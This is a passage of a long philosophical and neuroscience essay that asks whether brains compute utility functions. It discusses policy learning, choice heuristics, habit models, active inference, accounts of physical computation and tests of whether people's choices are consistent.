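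They doubt that anyone can measure value separately from choice, or that recordings from the OFC reveal it. But these doubts make their thesis plausible only if brains have another way to choose well, and they describe several.

### Learning actions directly

A learner can improve its policy without estimating what each action is worth. Direct policy learning works like this:

1. The learner keeps a weight for each action in each situation. The higher the weight, the more often it takes that action.
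2. It acts and receives some reward.
3. It checks whether the result was better or worse than it expected.
4. It raises the action's weight if the result was better, and lowers it if the result was worse.

In an *actor–critic* learner, the *critic* estimates V, the value of the whole situation, averaged over the actions the learner tends to take there. The *actor* holds the weights. Both learn from the same prediction error, δ. Some neuroscientists think the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, work this way.

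Hayden and Niv's example has four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Suppose a monkey has a lever for each action, and that V and all the weights start at 0. Each trial ends with the juice, so the error is the number of drops minus V. After each press, the monkey's brain adds half of the error to V and half to the weight of the lever it pressed.

| Lever pressed | Drops | V before | Error δ | Lever's new weight | V after |
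|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Second | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 2.13 |
| First | 1 | 2.13 | −1.13 | −0.56 | 1.56 |

The third and fourth levers give the same reward, but the third has twice the weight because the monkey tried it when the critic's prediction was zero. If the monkey had tried the levers in order from first to fourth, the first would have ended with a weight of 0.5 and the fourth with 0.44, although the fourth gives three times the reward.

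Further experience corrects such mistakes. As V rises towards 3, the first two levers produce negative prediction errors whenever the monkey tries them, and their weights fall. The third and fourth produce positive errors until V reaches 3, but the monkey more often presses whichever has the higher weight, so that lever gains more of the remaining weight. In Hayden and Niv's illustration the final weights are 0, 0, 1 and 0, though they could equally have been 0, 0, 0 and 1. Shortly before then they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. Nobody could work out from either list that the levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. The critic doesn't contain these amounts either, because it has only one value for the whole situation.

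A learner that stored a value for each lever would end with 1, 2, 3 and 3, and would switch to the fourth lever at once if the third broke. A policy learner with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would not favour the fourth lever over the first until it had tried them again. Some evidence suggests that animals learn policies directly. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, for example, a policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model.

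### Rules that skip the total

People can also choose well among options they have never tried. A woman looking for a flat could combine the price, size and location of each one into a total. She could also rule out every flat without a second bedroom, then every flat far from a station, and continue until one is left. Or she could take the flat that is best on the most attributes. According to Hayden and Niv, laboratory studies suggest that people prefer to compare all the options on one attribute before they look at the next. Someone adding up the value of each option in turn would look at all the attributes of one option before moving on to another.

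In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a rule of this kind for gambles. When no money can be lost, a person choosing between two simple gambles goes through up to three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amounts each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those smallest amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower probability of paying its minimum.
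3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Suppose a person must choose between an 80% chance of winning 4,000 and a certain 3,000. The worst outcomes of the two options are 0 and 3,000, a difference of 3,000. A tenth of the largest prize is 400, which the heuristic rounds to 500 on the assumption that people think in round numbers. The difference is far above 500, so the person stops there and takes the certain 3,000 without considering the chance of winning the gamble. In the original experiment, 80% of people took the certain 3,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average.

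Now suppose the choice is between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Both gambles can pay nothing, and the probabilities of that, 80% and 75%, are too close to settle the choice. The choice therefore depends on the top prize, and 65% of people did choose the chance of 4,000. No utility function fits the majority choice in both cases. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 3,000 to have more than four fifths of the utility of 4,000, and the second requires it to have less.

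Brandstätter and colleagues found that the priority heuristic predicted the majority's choice in all 14 problems of a well-known set, and in 87% of 90 problems with more complicated lotteries. A later version of prospect theory, using parameters fitted to other data, averaged 64% and 73% on the two sets. This is impressive for a rule with no adjustable parameters, but a rule can predict what most people chose without describing how anyone chose it. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, which tested the mental steps that the priority heuristic assumes, reports that strict tests of other simple heuristics had led to a more critical view of their validity and scope.

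The heuristic also predicts some choices that almost nobody would make. Given a certain $100 or a 99% chance of $1,000, it predicts that people will take the $100, because the minimum amounts differ by a tenth of the top prize. Brandstätter and colleagues say that the heuristic does not apply to easy choices, in which the expected values are strikingly different. But the chooser then needs a way to tell which choices are easy, and one way would be to estimate each gamble's value roughly.

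*Decision by sampling*, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, replaces computed values with a count of favourable comparisons. To judge a prize of $50, a person compares it with a few other sums that come to mind. If these are $5, $10, $20, $40 and $100, the prize is larger than four of the five. The person only has to judge which of two sums is larger each time. The model can explain why extra money seems to matter less when people are thinking about large sums. Most sums that people meet are small, so a rise from $10 to $30 passes more remembered sums than a rise from $1,010 to $1,030. Bernoulli's curve would then reflect the contents of memory, and the brain would not need to store it.

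The count of four out of five is still a number that can guide a choice, but it is not value in Hayden and Niv's sense, because it depends on the sample as well as the prize. If the person had just been reading about house prices, the same $50 might be smaller than every amount in the sample.

### Habits as repetition

People can brush their teeth in the morning without doing a calculation or applying a rule about attributes. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed two laws relevant to such habits more than a century ago. His law of effect, which later became a foundation of reinforcement learning, is that actions that lead to rewards become more likely. His less well-known law of exercise is that people tend to repeat what they have done, regardless of reward.

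Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig built a model of the second law in *Habits without values* (2019). Each time an animal takes an action in some situation, the strength H of that habit moves a fraction α of the way towards 1:

H becomes H + α(1 − H)

Habits of doing something else in the same situation weaken by the same fraction. If α is 0.1, the strength of a new habit is 0.1 after one repetition, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty. The equation does not include reward, so the model can explain why a well-trained animal keeps pressing a lever after it no longer wants the food, and why people in experiments tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome.

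An animal that only repeated its past actions would never learn anything useful, so the model includes a second system that learns the values of actions. The habit system repeats whatever the animal does often. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate an animal choosing between two actions. For the first 1,000 trials, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was. Then the odds were swapped. The value system soon assigned B the higher value, but the habit system went on favouring A until the simulated animal had chosen B consistently enough to form a new habit.

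The evidence that repetition alone strengthens human habits is mixed. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) found that it does, but *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found no such effect from extra repetition. Even if Miller and colleagues' model is right, it supports only the modest part of Hayden and Niv's thesis. Miller and colleagues equate the quantity in their value system with what economists call utility, so on their account the brain computes utility while an action is new and relies on it less as the action becomes routine.

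### How a swarm chooses a home

Hayden and Niv use honeybees to show how a group can choose well when none of its members knows what the options are worth. A swarm that needs a new home sends out scouts. Potential sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size, exposure to wind and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and checks them poorly. If the site seems good enough, she returns and signals how good she found it. Other bees then join the supporters of one site or another, and sites with more supporters attract still more, until one site wins.

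Together, the scouts have far more information than any one of them. If 100 scouts each checked four of the twenty features at random, they would check each feature about twenty times. But no bee collects these reports and adds them up. The number of supporters a site ends up with doesn't measure its value either, because supporters recruit more supporters, and a site that was only slightly better than its rivals can still end up with almost all of them.

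An experimenter who counted each site's supporters would still find that the count tended to rise with the site's quality, and might conclude that the count was the swarm's value signal. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists may be making this mistake about neurons. A realist can answer that the scouts' combined signals roughly measure each site's quality early on, before recruitment magnifies the differences. Wu and Glimcher's theory also has groups of cells compete, and it doesn't require any single cell to hold an option's full value. The swarm is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that some part must hold the total value, but a weaker one to the idea that value is spread across many parts.

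### Sripada's replies

Sripada has two arguments that even policy learners depend on value.

One argument is that a policy-learning algorithm aims at the optimal policy, which by definition brings the highest expected value. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal policy is to play each move a third of the time, and a player who has learned it has in effect learned that this mixture maximizes expected value. So the policy carries some information about value, but very little. We can infer from weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 that no lever is better than the third, but not whether the second gives two drops or none. Sripada himself says that a common currency must represent magnitudes, and by that standard a finished policy doesn't contain one.

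The example of the cook, whose brain strengthened each habit according to the total reward that followed it, illustrates his other argument. These totals have magnitudes, since a larger total changes the weights more, and they let the learner compare ways of behaving. Sripada concludes that they do everything a common currency is supposed to do, and he extends this conclusion to all reinforcement learning algorithms, including those people call value-free.

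This is a much better argument. If a monkey's brain could not weigh three drops of juice against the risk of a snake bite, it could not tell whether a trip to the tree had gone better or worse than expected. Hayden and Niv largely accept the point but add that some algorithms can work with evaluations that apply only to the options at hand.

Sripada replies that people must first select a heuristic. They tend to select well, using quick rules when one or two attributes are enough to decide and more thorough comparisons when many attributes matter. He cites a theory by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which people learn the *value of computation* of each strategy, which is the benefit of the decisions it leads to minus the value of the time it takes. Suppose that comparing ten flats in full usually brings a benefit of 10 and takes time worth 6, while ruling flats out one attribute at a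 time brings a benefit of 8 and takes time worth 1. The net values are 4 and 7, so the flat-hunter uses the quicker method. Lieder and Griffiths tested four predictions of their theory against three simpler accounts of how people pick strategies, and the results favoured theirs.

The 7 in this example is the value of a method, not of a flat. The flat-hunter could use the method to find a good home without her brain assigning a number to the home. Hayden and Niv can therefore accept the theory without giving up their thesis. Sripada calls his position a middle ground and concedes that the critics are right about how a person carries out a heuristic.

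Perhaps nothing selects between strategies in this way. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, explain conflicts between habits and goals without any unit that decides which should be in charge. In their model, support from habits and goals accumulates together until one action has enough. The model does not need Sripada's meta-level currency, but because it combines habits and goals in one running total, it still uses something like a common scale at the moment of choice.

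### Does a teaching signal make the choice a computation of utility?

One reason to think the brain chooses without computing value is that a quantity can shape behaviour without the animal computing it. For example, a sea slug stops eating while it lays eggs. Evolution shaped this behaviour according to its effect on a single quantity, the number of surviving offspring, but the slug does not compute that number when it stops eating. If being shaped by a quantity counted as computing it, every reflex would be a computation of biological fitness.

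The comparison is imperfect, because natural selection happens outside the animal and reward learning happens inside its brain. A brain that learns policies from reward contains a quantity that measures how good outcomes are, but it does not use that quantity when it chooses. In the example with the levers, the juice produces a reward of 3 on one trial, and the monkey's later choice depends only on the weights. Even the signal that reaches the actor measures the juice's worth only relative to what the critic expected. Three drops produced an error of 3 when the monkey pressed the third lever and 1.5 when it pressed the fourth, because the critic's expectations had risen in between.

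A simulation by Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, shows how far a learned policy can drift from the rewards that trained it. Their artificial agent has two networks. One is free to learn complicated behaviour, while the other learns a simpler default policy that imitates the first as well as it can. The agent learns by maximizing

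reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + departure from the default policy)

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. The researchers trained it to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and one place came up more often than the other. The complete agent could reach both. When they removed the first network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent place, even when the cue indicated the other one. Some people with damage to the OFC make similar mistakes, and head for familiar destinations when they have been told to go somewhere new. Scalar reward had trained both networks, but the default policy alone could not use the goal that determined where the reward was.

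A scalar teaching signal therefore supports the claim that the brain assigns something like utilities to outcomes, but not the further claim that it chooses by comparing the utilities of its options. The two claims also predict different experimental results. If an experimenter could silence the reward signal in a fully trained policy learner, the animal should keep choosing as before but stop learning from new outcomes. An animal that chooses by comparing values should start to choose badly as soon as the experimenter silences the signals it compares.

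Value is less cleanly separated from choice in an animal that is still learning. The animal's current weights reflect past rewards, so value still influences its choices, with a delay.

### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a theory, *active inference*, that appears to remove reward even from learning. In this theory, an animal's brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and the animal acts to make those predictions come true. Some predictions are built in. A mammal expects to be warm, for example, so when it feels cold it moves somewhere warmer. Formally, the animal minimizes *free energy*, a measure related to how surprising its sensations are under its model of the world.

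In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston and colleagues used this approach to solve a standard reinforcement learning problem within a handful of trials, without a value function. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011), Friston and Ao asked whether reward is needed at all to explain adaptive behaviour. They concluded that an optimal policy corresponds to prior expectations about how the state of the world will change.

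It is not clear that this differs from having utilities. In later versions of the theory, an animal that is planning scores each action as

score(a) = Σ p(o|a) ln p*(o) + expected information gain

Here p(o|a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, as before, and p*(o) is the probability the built-in expectations give it. The first part is the formula for expected utility with ln p*(o) in place of u(o). Suppose an animal expects to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. The logarithms are about −0.1 and −2.3. A burrow that is warm 80% of the time then scores about −0.5, and a field that is warm 30% of the time scores about −1.6. An animal with utilities of −0.1 for warmth and −2.3 for cold would also choose the burrow. Conversely, any list of utilities for a finite set of outcomes can be turned into expectations that rank actions the same way.

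The second part of the formula favours actions that teach the animal about its situation. Miller and colleagues describe a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze that doesn't know which arm contains a reward. Instead of guessing, which would fail half the time, the agent first visits a coloured cue that shows where the reward is. After about twenty trials, it has learned that the reward stays in one place and goes straight there. An ordinary planner would also visit the cue, since the information makes a reward more likely. The two theories differ clearly only when information has no further use. An active-inference agent would still seek it, while an expected-utility maximizer would not, unless it assigned utility to knowledge itself.

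So when an active-inference agent plans, its built-in preferences function as utilities. They are on a common scale, because the logarithms for warmth and food can be added. Miller and colleagues say that this part of the theory uses a notion of expected value, and that only the habits the agent forms by observing its own behaviour do not depend on it. Sripada notes that researchers still disagree about whether theories of this family implicitly rely on value.

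Active inference may still be right about where preferences come from, or about how the brain acts on them. But its equations could describe behaviour without describing anything in the brain. In *Nothing but a useful tool?*, Colombo (2022) discusses a similar dispute about the boundary the theory draws between an animal and its surroundings. Some philosophers think this boundary is real, while others treat it as a modelling device. If the preferences in the equations are only a modelling device too, active inference is another as-if model, and the brain might choose without using utilities, or expectations that serve the same purpose.

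## What it would take for a brain to compute a utility function

The equations of active inference, like those of economics, can fit an animal's behaviour without showing whether its brain works through them. To decide whether it does, we need to know what working through an equation would involve. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information:

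- The computational level: what the system works out, and why.
- The algorithmic level: the steps it takes, and how it encodes the quantities involved.
- The implementational level: the physical parts that carry out the steps.

A shop till works out what a customer owes by adding digits from right to left and carrying, and it may use gears or transistors.

Economists who treat utility as an as-if model claim only that the shopper ends up with the bundle that has the highest utility, which is a claim at the computational level. Wu and Glimcher make claims at all three levels. Piantadosi and Hayden's heuristic picks the same gamble as a comparison of expected rewards, so the two are identical at the computational level, but only the comparison produces a total for each gamble. "The brain computes a utility function" can therefore mean that the brain makes the choices that would maximize a utility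 function, or that it assigns each option a number and chooses by comparing the numbers. The first claim is weaker and holds for any animal whose choices are consistent enough. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which is a claim at the algorithmic level.

### Three accounts of physical computation

We also need to know what it takes for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a simple answer, now called the *mapping account*. On this account, a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's steps so that the states occur in the same order as the steps.

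This is far too easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that passes through four temperatures as it warms in the morning sun. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock counts as having computed a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the last. We could also label the first temperature "60% chance of rain", the second "umbrella 5, no umbrella 4" and the third "take the umbrella", and the rock would count as having computed the walker's expected utilities. Labels added afterwards don't rule out any physical process, just as a utility function that gives 1 to whatever someone did doesn't rule out any choice.

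Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. Requiring the right inputs and outputs helps only partly, because a system that has them still matches every procedure that would produce those outputs from those inputs. On this view, a monkey that chose well between gambles would be both computing expected rewards and following Piantadosi and Hayden's heuristic, so we could not dispute which of the two it was doing.

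Philosophers have responded by restricting the mapping. Jack Copeland objects that the labels were chosen to fit a computation whose result was already known. A genuine computation must also give the right results in conditions that did not arise. If the chance of rain were 30%, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 7 and the walker should leave it, but the rock would warm up exactly as before. Others require each state to cause the next, but the rock warms because of the sun, not because of its earlier states. David Chalmers adds that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system. In a diner's brain, separate parts would have to hold the values of the soup and the salad, so that one value could change without the other.

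Even with these restrictions, almost everything computes something. The stricter *mechanistic account* limits computation to mechanisms whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to rules that do not depend on what the states are made of. A stomach's parts have functions, but it does not compute, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food. Addition can be done with gears or transistors. On this account, a brain computes utility only if some of its parts have the function of producing and comparing value signals. A brain signal could rise with value without having this function, just as a calculator may get warmer as it works harder even though the heat plays no part in the calculation.

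According to the *semantic account*, a system computes only if its states represent something. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends a version on which laptops and nervous systems compute but stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not. For a brain to compute a utility function on this account, a firing rate would have to represent how good an option is. Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another, but reliable correlation cannot be enough here. Attention and arousal also correlate with value, so a firing rate could correlate with value by tracking one of them instead.

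Scientists may not have to settle that question. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, imagines finding a computer on a beach. To understand it, we would study its inputs and outputs, then describe its electrical impulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. These descriptions link each part of a model to a part of the machine, so we can test whether the model is wrong. A neuroscientist who says that certain cells represent the value of the grape juice is likewise specifying which term in the equation those cells must behave like. This reading is the most useful one for experimenters because it lets them ask about causes instead of meaning.

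### What "literally" means

In 2005 Glimcher and two colleagues wrote that neurons derive the desirability of each action by a real physical computation. Vromen (2010), in *On the surprising finding that expected utility is literally computed*, argues that the truth of such claims depends on what "literal computation" means. If it means deliberate choice, the findings do not show that the brain literally computes expected utility. They also do not support expected utility theory as an account of how people and markets behave, because a theory can predict neural activity in a few tasks and still predict behaviour badly. Vromen thinks the findings do suggest that the theory is useful for understanding decisions at the neural level, and that once we accept this, the findings are no longer surprising.

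A reasonable standard for saying that a system computes a function is that the quantities in the equation exist in the system and have the effects that the equation implies. The process need not be conscious or deliberate, since a calculator adds without deliberating. But a useful model of the system is not enough, since computer models can predict the flow of a river, and the river does not compute its own flow. Vromen is right that success at one level does not guarantee success at another. For example, a circuit could compute expected utility perfectly in a person whose reflexes often overrode it.

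### Four tests

The accounts of computation suggest four tests of whether a chooser computes expected utility:

1. Variation: some internal state varies with the utility of the options, including options the chooser has never met.
2. Construction: that state depends on how likely the chooser takes each outcome to be and on how good each outcome is for the chooser.
3. Use: the process that settles the choice compares these states.
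4. Intervention: if someone changes one of these states directly, the choice changes as the utility function predicts.

Requiring the brain to value new options rules out stored answers and labels fitted afterwards. A monkey that has learned only weights for four levers has no weight for a fifth. The test of construction excludes cached values, which don't change after a thirsty rat drinks its fill. The test of use excludes by-products, such as the warmth a calculator gives off. If the brain of Sripada's cook used value only to strengthen her habits, it would fail the test of use when she picked up the pan, though the process that adjusts her habits might pass.

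The hypothesis makes its most precise predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the utility signals. For the walker, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If an experimenter could use an electric current to add 0.5 to the signal for leaving it, the walker should still take the umbrella, apart from noise. Adding 2 should make her leave it, and adding 2 to both signals should make no difference. If the current just made her grab whatever was nearest, her choices would not follow this pattern.

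Finding brain activity that varies with value proves little by itself. *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist* (Gessell, 2021) illustrates this with an invented researcher who believes in Immanuel Kant's eighteenth-century psychology. Hermann scans people while they reflect on propositions, and concludes that the active areas are responsible for Kant's "faculty of judgment". But any task produces some pattern of brain activity, so finding a pattern cannot show that the concept behind the task was the right one. Gessell concludes that we should lean towards treating mental concepts as instruments. The argument is strong against studies that only look for correlations with value, but weaker against a theory that also predicts what happens when someone alters the signal, because an arbitrary concept might fail that test.

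### A thermostat and a calculator

A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves as if it had a utility function, such as minus the distance between the room's temperature and 20. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch when the room is cold. The utility is −2 at both 18 and 22 degrees, but the strip is bent by different amounts, so its bend varies with temperature rather than utility. The strip also fails the test of construction, because it bends in the same way even if the boiler has broken down and turning on the heating would achieve nothing. And the thermostat has no separate states for "heating on" and "heating off" that it could compare.

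The thermostat partly passes the intervention test, because warming the strip with a finger turns the heating off. Changing a state can therefore have a predictable effect on the outcome even when the state isn't a utility. An engineer could build a controller that passed all four tests. It would forecast the room's temperature with the heating on and with it off, score each forecast as minus its distance from 20 degrees, and choose the option with the higher score. If it forecast 19 degrees with the heating on and 17 with it off, the scores would be −1 and −3, and it would turn the heating on. This controller would be a simple device, no more conscious than the metal strip.

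A pocket calculator has the opposite strengths. If the walker types in 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, it displays 4, and it works equally well for other probabilities and utilities. But the beliefs and preferences are the walker's. A shopper would press the same keys to find the total price of 0.6 kilograms of something free and 0.4 kilograms of cherries at $10 a kilogram. The calculator computes a weighted sum, and only its place in the walker's decision makes the result an expected utility. The walker and the calculator together could pass all four tests. Her choice would depend on the display, so if a fault made it show 6 instead of 4, she would leave her umbrella at home.

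A brain circuit that multiplies and adds might likewise serve perception in one task and choice in another. Finding the right arithmetic would therefore not be enough to show that the circuit computes utility. Its inputs would also have to carry the animal's beliefs and preferences, and its outputs would have to go to whatever selects the action.

### "Only an approximation"

No brain would pass these tests perfectly. Defenders of neural utility can say that the brain computes an approximation, just as an eight-digit calculator that gives 2 ÷ 3 as 0.6666667 is still dividing. Critics can answer that a brain that departs from expected utility is computing something else. For example, if a gambler treats a 10% chance as if it were 20%, a 10% chance of $100 seems worth $20 to her. She may be miscalculating the expected reward or correctly calculating some other formula.

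The accounts of computation differ on such cases. Suppose a computer programmed to compute a function f malfunctions and gives a different answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal version of the mapping account implies that it has computed another function, g. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to compute f, because computing f was its job. We know the computer's job because people designed it, but a brain circuit's job has to come from evolution or learning. Samuelson and Swinkels showed that selection could favour utilities that compensate for false beliefs or depend on the available alternatives, so we can't assume that the circuit's job is to compute expected utility and count every departure as a mistake.

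The pattern of the departures is better evidence. Suppose a brain rounds every expected utility to the nearest whole number. It cannot distinguish 4 from 4.4, but it never confuses 4 with 8, so it makes mistakes only when options are nearly tied, and it loses little utility when it does.

Or suppose the walker estimates the utility of leaving her umbrella at home by imagining a few mornings and averaging their utilities. Each imagined morning has a 0.4 probability of being dry, with a utility of 10, and is otherwise wet, with a utility of 0. She then compares the average with 5, the utility of taking the umbrella.

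| Mornings imagined | Chance that she wrongly leaves the umbrella |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

She does badly when she imagines only one morning, but her mistakes disappear as she imagines more, so her method approximates expected utility. Someone who always goes for the largest prize isn't approximating it, because he would take a 1% chance of $1,000 over a certain $900 however long he thought. In Stewart, Chater and Brown's decision by sampling, as comparisons accumulate, the score for $50 settles on its rank among the sums in memory, which need not match any fixed utility. The pruning that Huys and colleagues found also doesn't look like an approximation, because people kept doing it when it cost them money.

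The claim that the brain computes only an approximation of a utility function can be tested if its defenders say in advance where the errors will occur, how large they will be and what will reduce them. If they call each departure an approximation error only after seeing it, the claim fits any behaviour, just as a utility function can be assigned to a rock.

### Is computation itself an idealization?

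Some philosophers think that even a perfect fit would not show that the brain computes. Mazviita Chirimuuta makes this case in *The Brain Abstracted*, which Burnston (2024) reviews. She argues that the brain is too complicated for literal description. No two of its billions of neurons are exactly alike, and it changes constantly, so neuroscientists study simplified versions of it that are partly their own creation. In her view, computation is an analogy that helps researchers pick out the few physical processes that matter for a task and treat the rest as background, but its success does not show what the brain is really like. She also argues that brains differ from computers, for example in lacking a sequence of algorithmic stages.

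Burnston admires Chirimuuta's book but thinks it treats scientific ideas as simpler and more fixed than they are. Neuroscientists now describe continuous changes in the activity of whole populations of cells as computations, and philosophers have developed accounts of analogue computation that cover such cases. A process without discrete stages could still be a computation in this sense. He also notes that Chirimuuta says outright that the brain could not be a computer, although on her own view she could only make that claim from within another simplified framework.

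Introducing his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Michael Kirchhoff writes that "the brain does not literally compute". He compares computation to the ideal gas of physics, which doesn't exist because its molecules would have no size. He still considers himself a realist because he thinks idealized models can help science reach approximately true descriptions.

The comparison with gases can also support the other side. The molecules without size are fictional, but the pressure in the same equation is real, and we can measure it with a gauge. Similarly, a utility that is noiseless, complete and wholly independent of the alternatives may well be fictional, but cells could still compare a noisy signal when an animal chooses. Having to leave out physical detail doesn't show that a system doesn't compute, because we also ignore most of what physically happens in a calculator's chip when we describe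 it as handling 1s and 0s.

Chirimuuta's and Kirchhoff's arguments are good reasons not to infer a mechanism from a model's success. But we still need tests like the four above to find out which parts of a particular model are fictional.

### The relativity problem

All four tests require a way to measure an option's utility. Experimenters infer it from choices, and Hayden and Niv argue that this creates a problem no experiment can overcome. Suppose we find cells whose firing perfectly matches value as measured from preferences. They might be value cells, or they might only reflect preference, which can change for reasons unrelated to an option's worth. To find out, we need a case in which value and preference differ. If they never measurably differ, we have no such case, and if they do, it is unclear how to define value. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because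 there is no external frame of reference against which to calibrate value.

They add that choices are an impure measure of value. People tend to press the same button again, and they favour whatever they have looked at longest. A researcher could count these influences as part of value, so that an apple is worth less just after an orange. But if value can depend on recent history in any way at all, it explains nothing beyond what the history already explains.

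*Cue-approach training* illustrates the problem because it changes people's preferences without changing the goods. In *Enhanced Bottom-Up and Reduced Top-Down fMRI Activity* (Botvinik-Nezer, Salomon and Schonberg, 2019), hungry volunteers first bid for each of 60 snacks. During training, they saw pictures of 40 of the snacks, one at a time, for a second each. For 30% of the pictures, always the same ones, a tone sounded about three quarters of a second in, and the volunteers had to press a button before the picture vanished. They went through the pictures twenty times in about 45 minutes and received no reward for pressing.

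Afterwards, the 36 volunteers included in the analysis chose between snacks for which they had originally bid similar amounts. Among the snacks they liked more, they chose the one that had come with the tone 59% of the time (chance would be 50%). A month later, the 27 who returned still did so 56% of the time. But the training made no detectable difference to their bids. When they looked at the well-liked snacks in a scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex had risen since before the training for the trained snacks but not for the untrained ones. However, when the researchers compared the two kinds of snack directly, they found a difference in visual areas but not in this region.

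Hayden and Niv cite this study as evidence that activity in the brain's supposed value areas follows preference even when economic value has not changed. That is correct if value means what someone would pay. But if value means what guides choice, then the training raised the value of the snacks and the brain signal rose with it, as Wu and Glimcher would predict. Whether the data count for or against a value signal therefore depends on how value is defined, as the relativity problem would lead us to expect.

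Alternatively, the training may have changed value on either definition. The shift from 50% to 59% in choices between nearly tied snacks might reflect a change too small to show up in the bids. It is also unclear why the training works. Salomon, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2018), in *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism*, tested it on 255 people in ten samples. The training increased preferences for faces and abstract patterns as well as snacks, but not for unpleasant pictures. It worked even when the tone was a harsh noise, so the effect can't simply come from associating the snacks with a pleasant sound.

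But the tone may have become rewarding in another way. *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (Itzkovitch, Oren and colleagues, 2025) mentions a recent proposal that the cue turns from a signal into a reinforcer, perhaps because people reward themselves internally for responding to it. The researchers trained 107 people, about half with a neutral cue and the rest with a cue that showed a sum of money they could win. Both groups' preferences shifted at first, but after six months only the neutral group's shift remained. If the cue becomes a reinforcer, the volunteers may have learned to value the snacks more, even though the ingredients were the same.

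### Breaking the circle

Hayden and Niv suggest that a true value signal should stay the same when training of this kind shifts preference. That seems like the wrong requirement for subjective value, because a signal that stayed the same while preferences changed would be unlikely to be their cause.

A better reply is that a value signal needs no outside calibration, because utility has no fixed zero or unit for a measurement to match. A theory of neural utility predicts relations between values, and experimenters can test these by fitting values to one group of choices and checking them against another. Suppose that, for a monkey, one drop of grape juice is worth three of apple, and one drop of apple is worth two of water. Its cells should then respond equally to one drop of grape and six of water, even before it has chosen between them. The fitting method does not guarantee this result.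 Hayden and Niv accept that some evidence about such relations would count, since they propose testing whether the signal for two offers together equals the signal for one offer worth as much as both.

Causal tests address the difference between value and preference more directly. On the realist view, value is an input to the decision and preference is the result. Stimulating the cells should not alter the choice if they only reflect a preference formed elsewhere. If the choice depends on them, stimulation should shift it by a predictable amount. For example, if a current raises the signal for one drop of grape by as much as an extra drop of apple raises the signal for apple, the monkey should become indifferent between one drop of grape and four drops of apple instead of three. The size of the shift matters because the thermostat's strip also responds to interference.

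These tests can show that a signal functions as utility in a particular task, but not what an option is worth independently of what the animal would do. Anyone who means the latter by "value" still faces the relativity problem. The structural tests also require the choices to be consistent. If a monkey's choices between grape and apple, apple and water, and grape and water are inconsistent with one another, there is no single set of values for its cells' activity to match.

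## Whether choices are consistent enough to have a utility function

How often choices contradict one another depends on the task. When people divide a budget or monkeys trade amounts of juice, some utility function usually fits their choices fairly well. The fit is worse when they choose between gambles, name prices or are offered a third option.

### Tests of GARP in people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults from a representative online panel. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, at an exchange rate that changed each time. The computer then picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in that account.

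GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so Choi and colleagues used an index devised by Afriat to measure how badly someone fails. The shopper who bought juice and chips spent $10 each week, but could have bought the other week's bundle for $8. If we count only $8 of each week's budget, the other bundle would use up all of it, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and the contradiction disappears. Her score is therefore 8/10, or 0.8. Someone who never violates GARP scores 1.

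The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954 on a harder test with 50 budgets. Younger, richer and better-educated people in the Dutch sample were more consistent. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education, so the score seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment.

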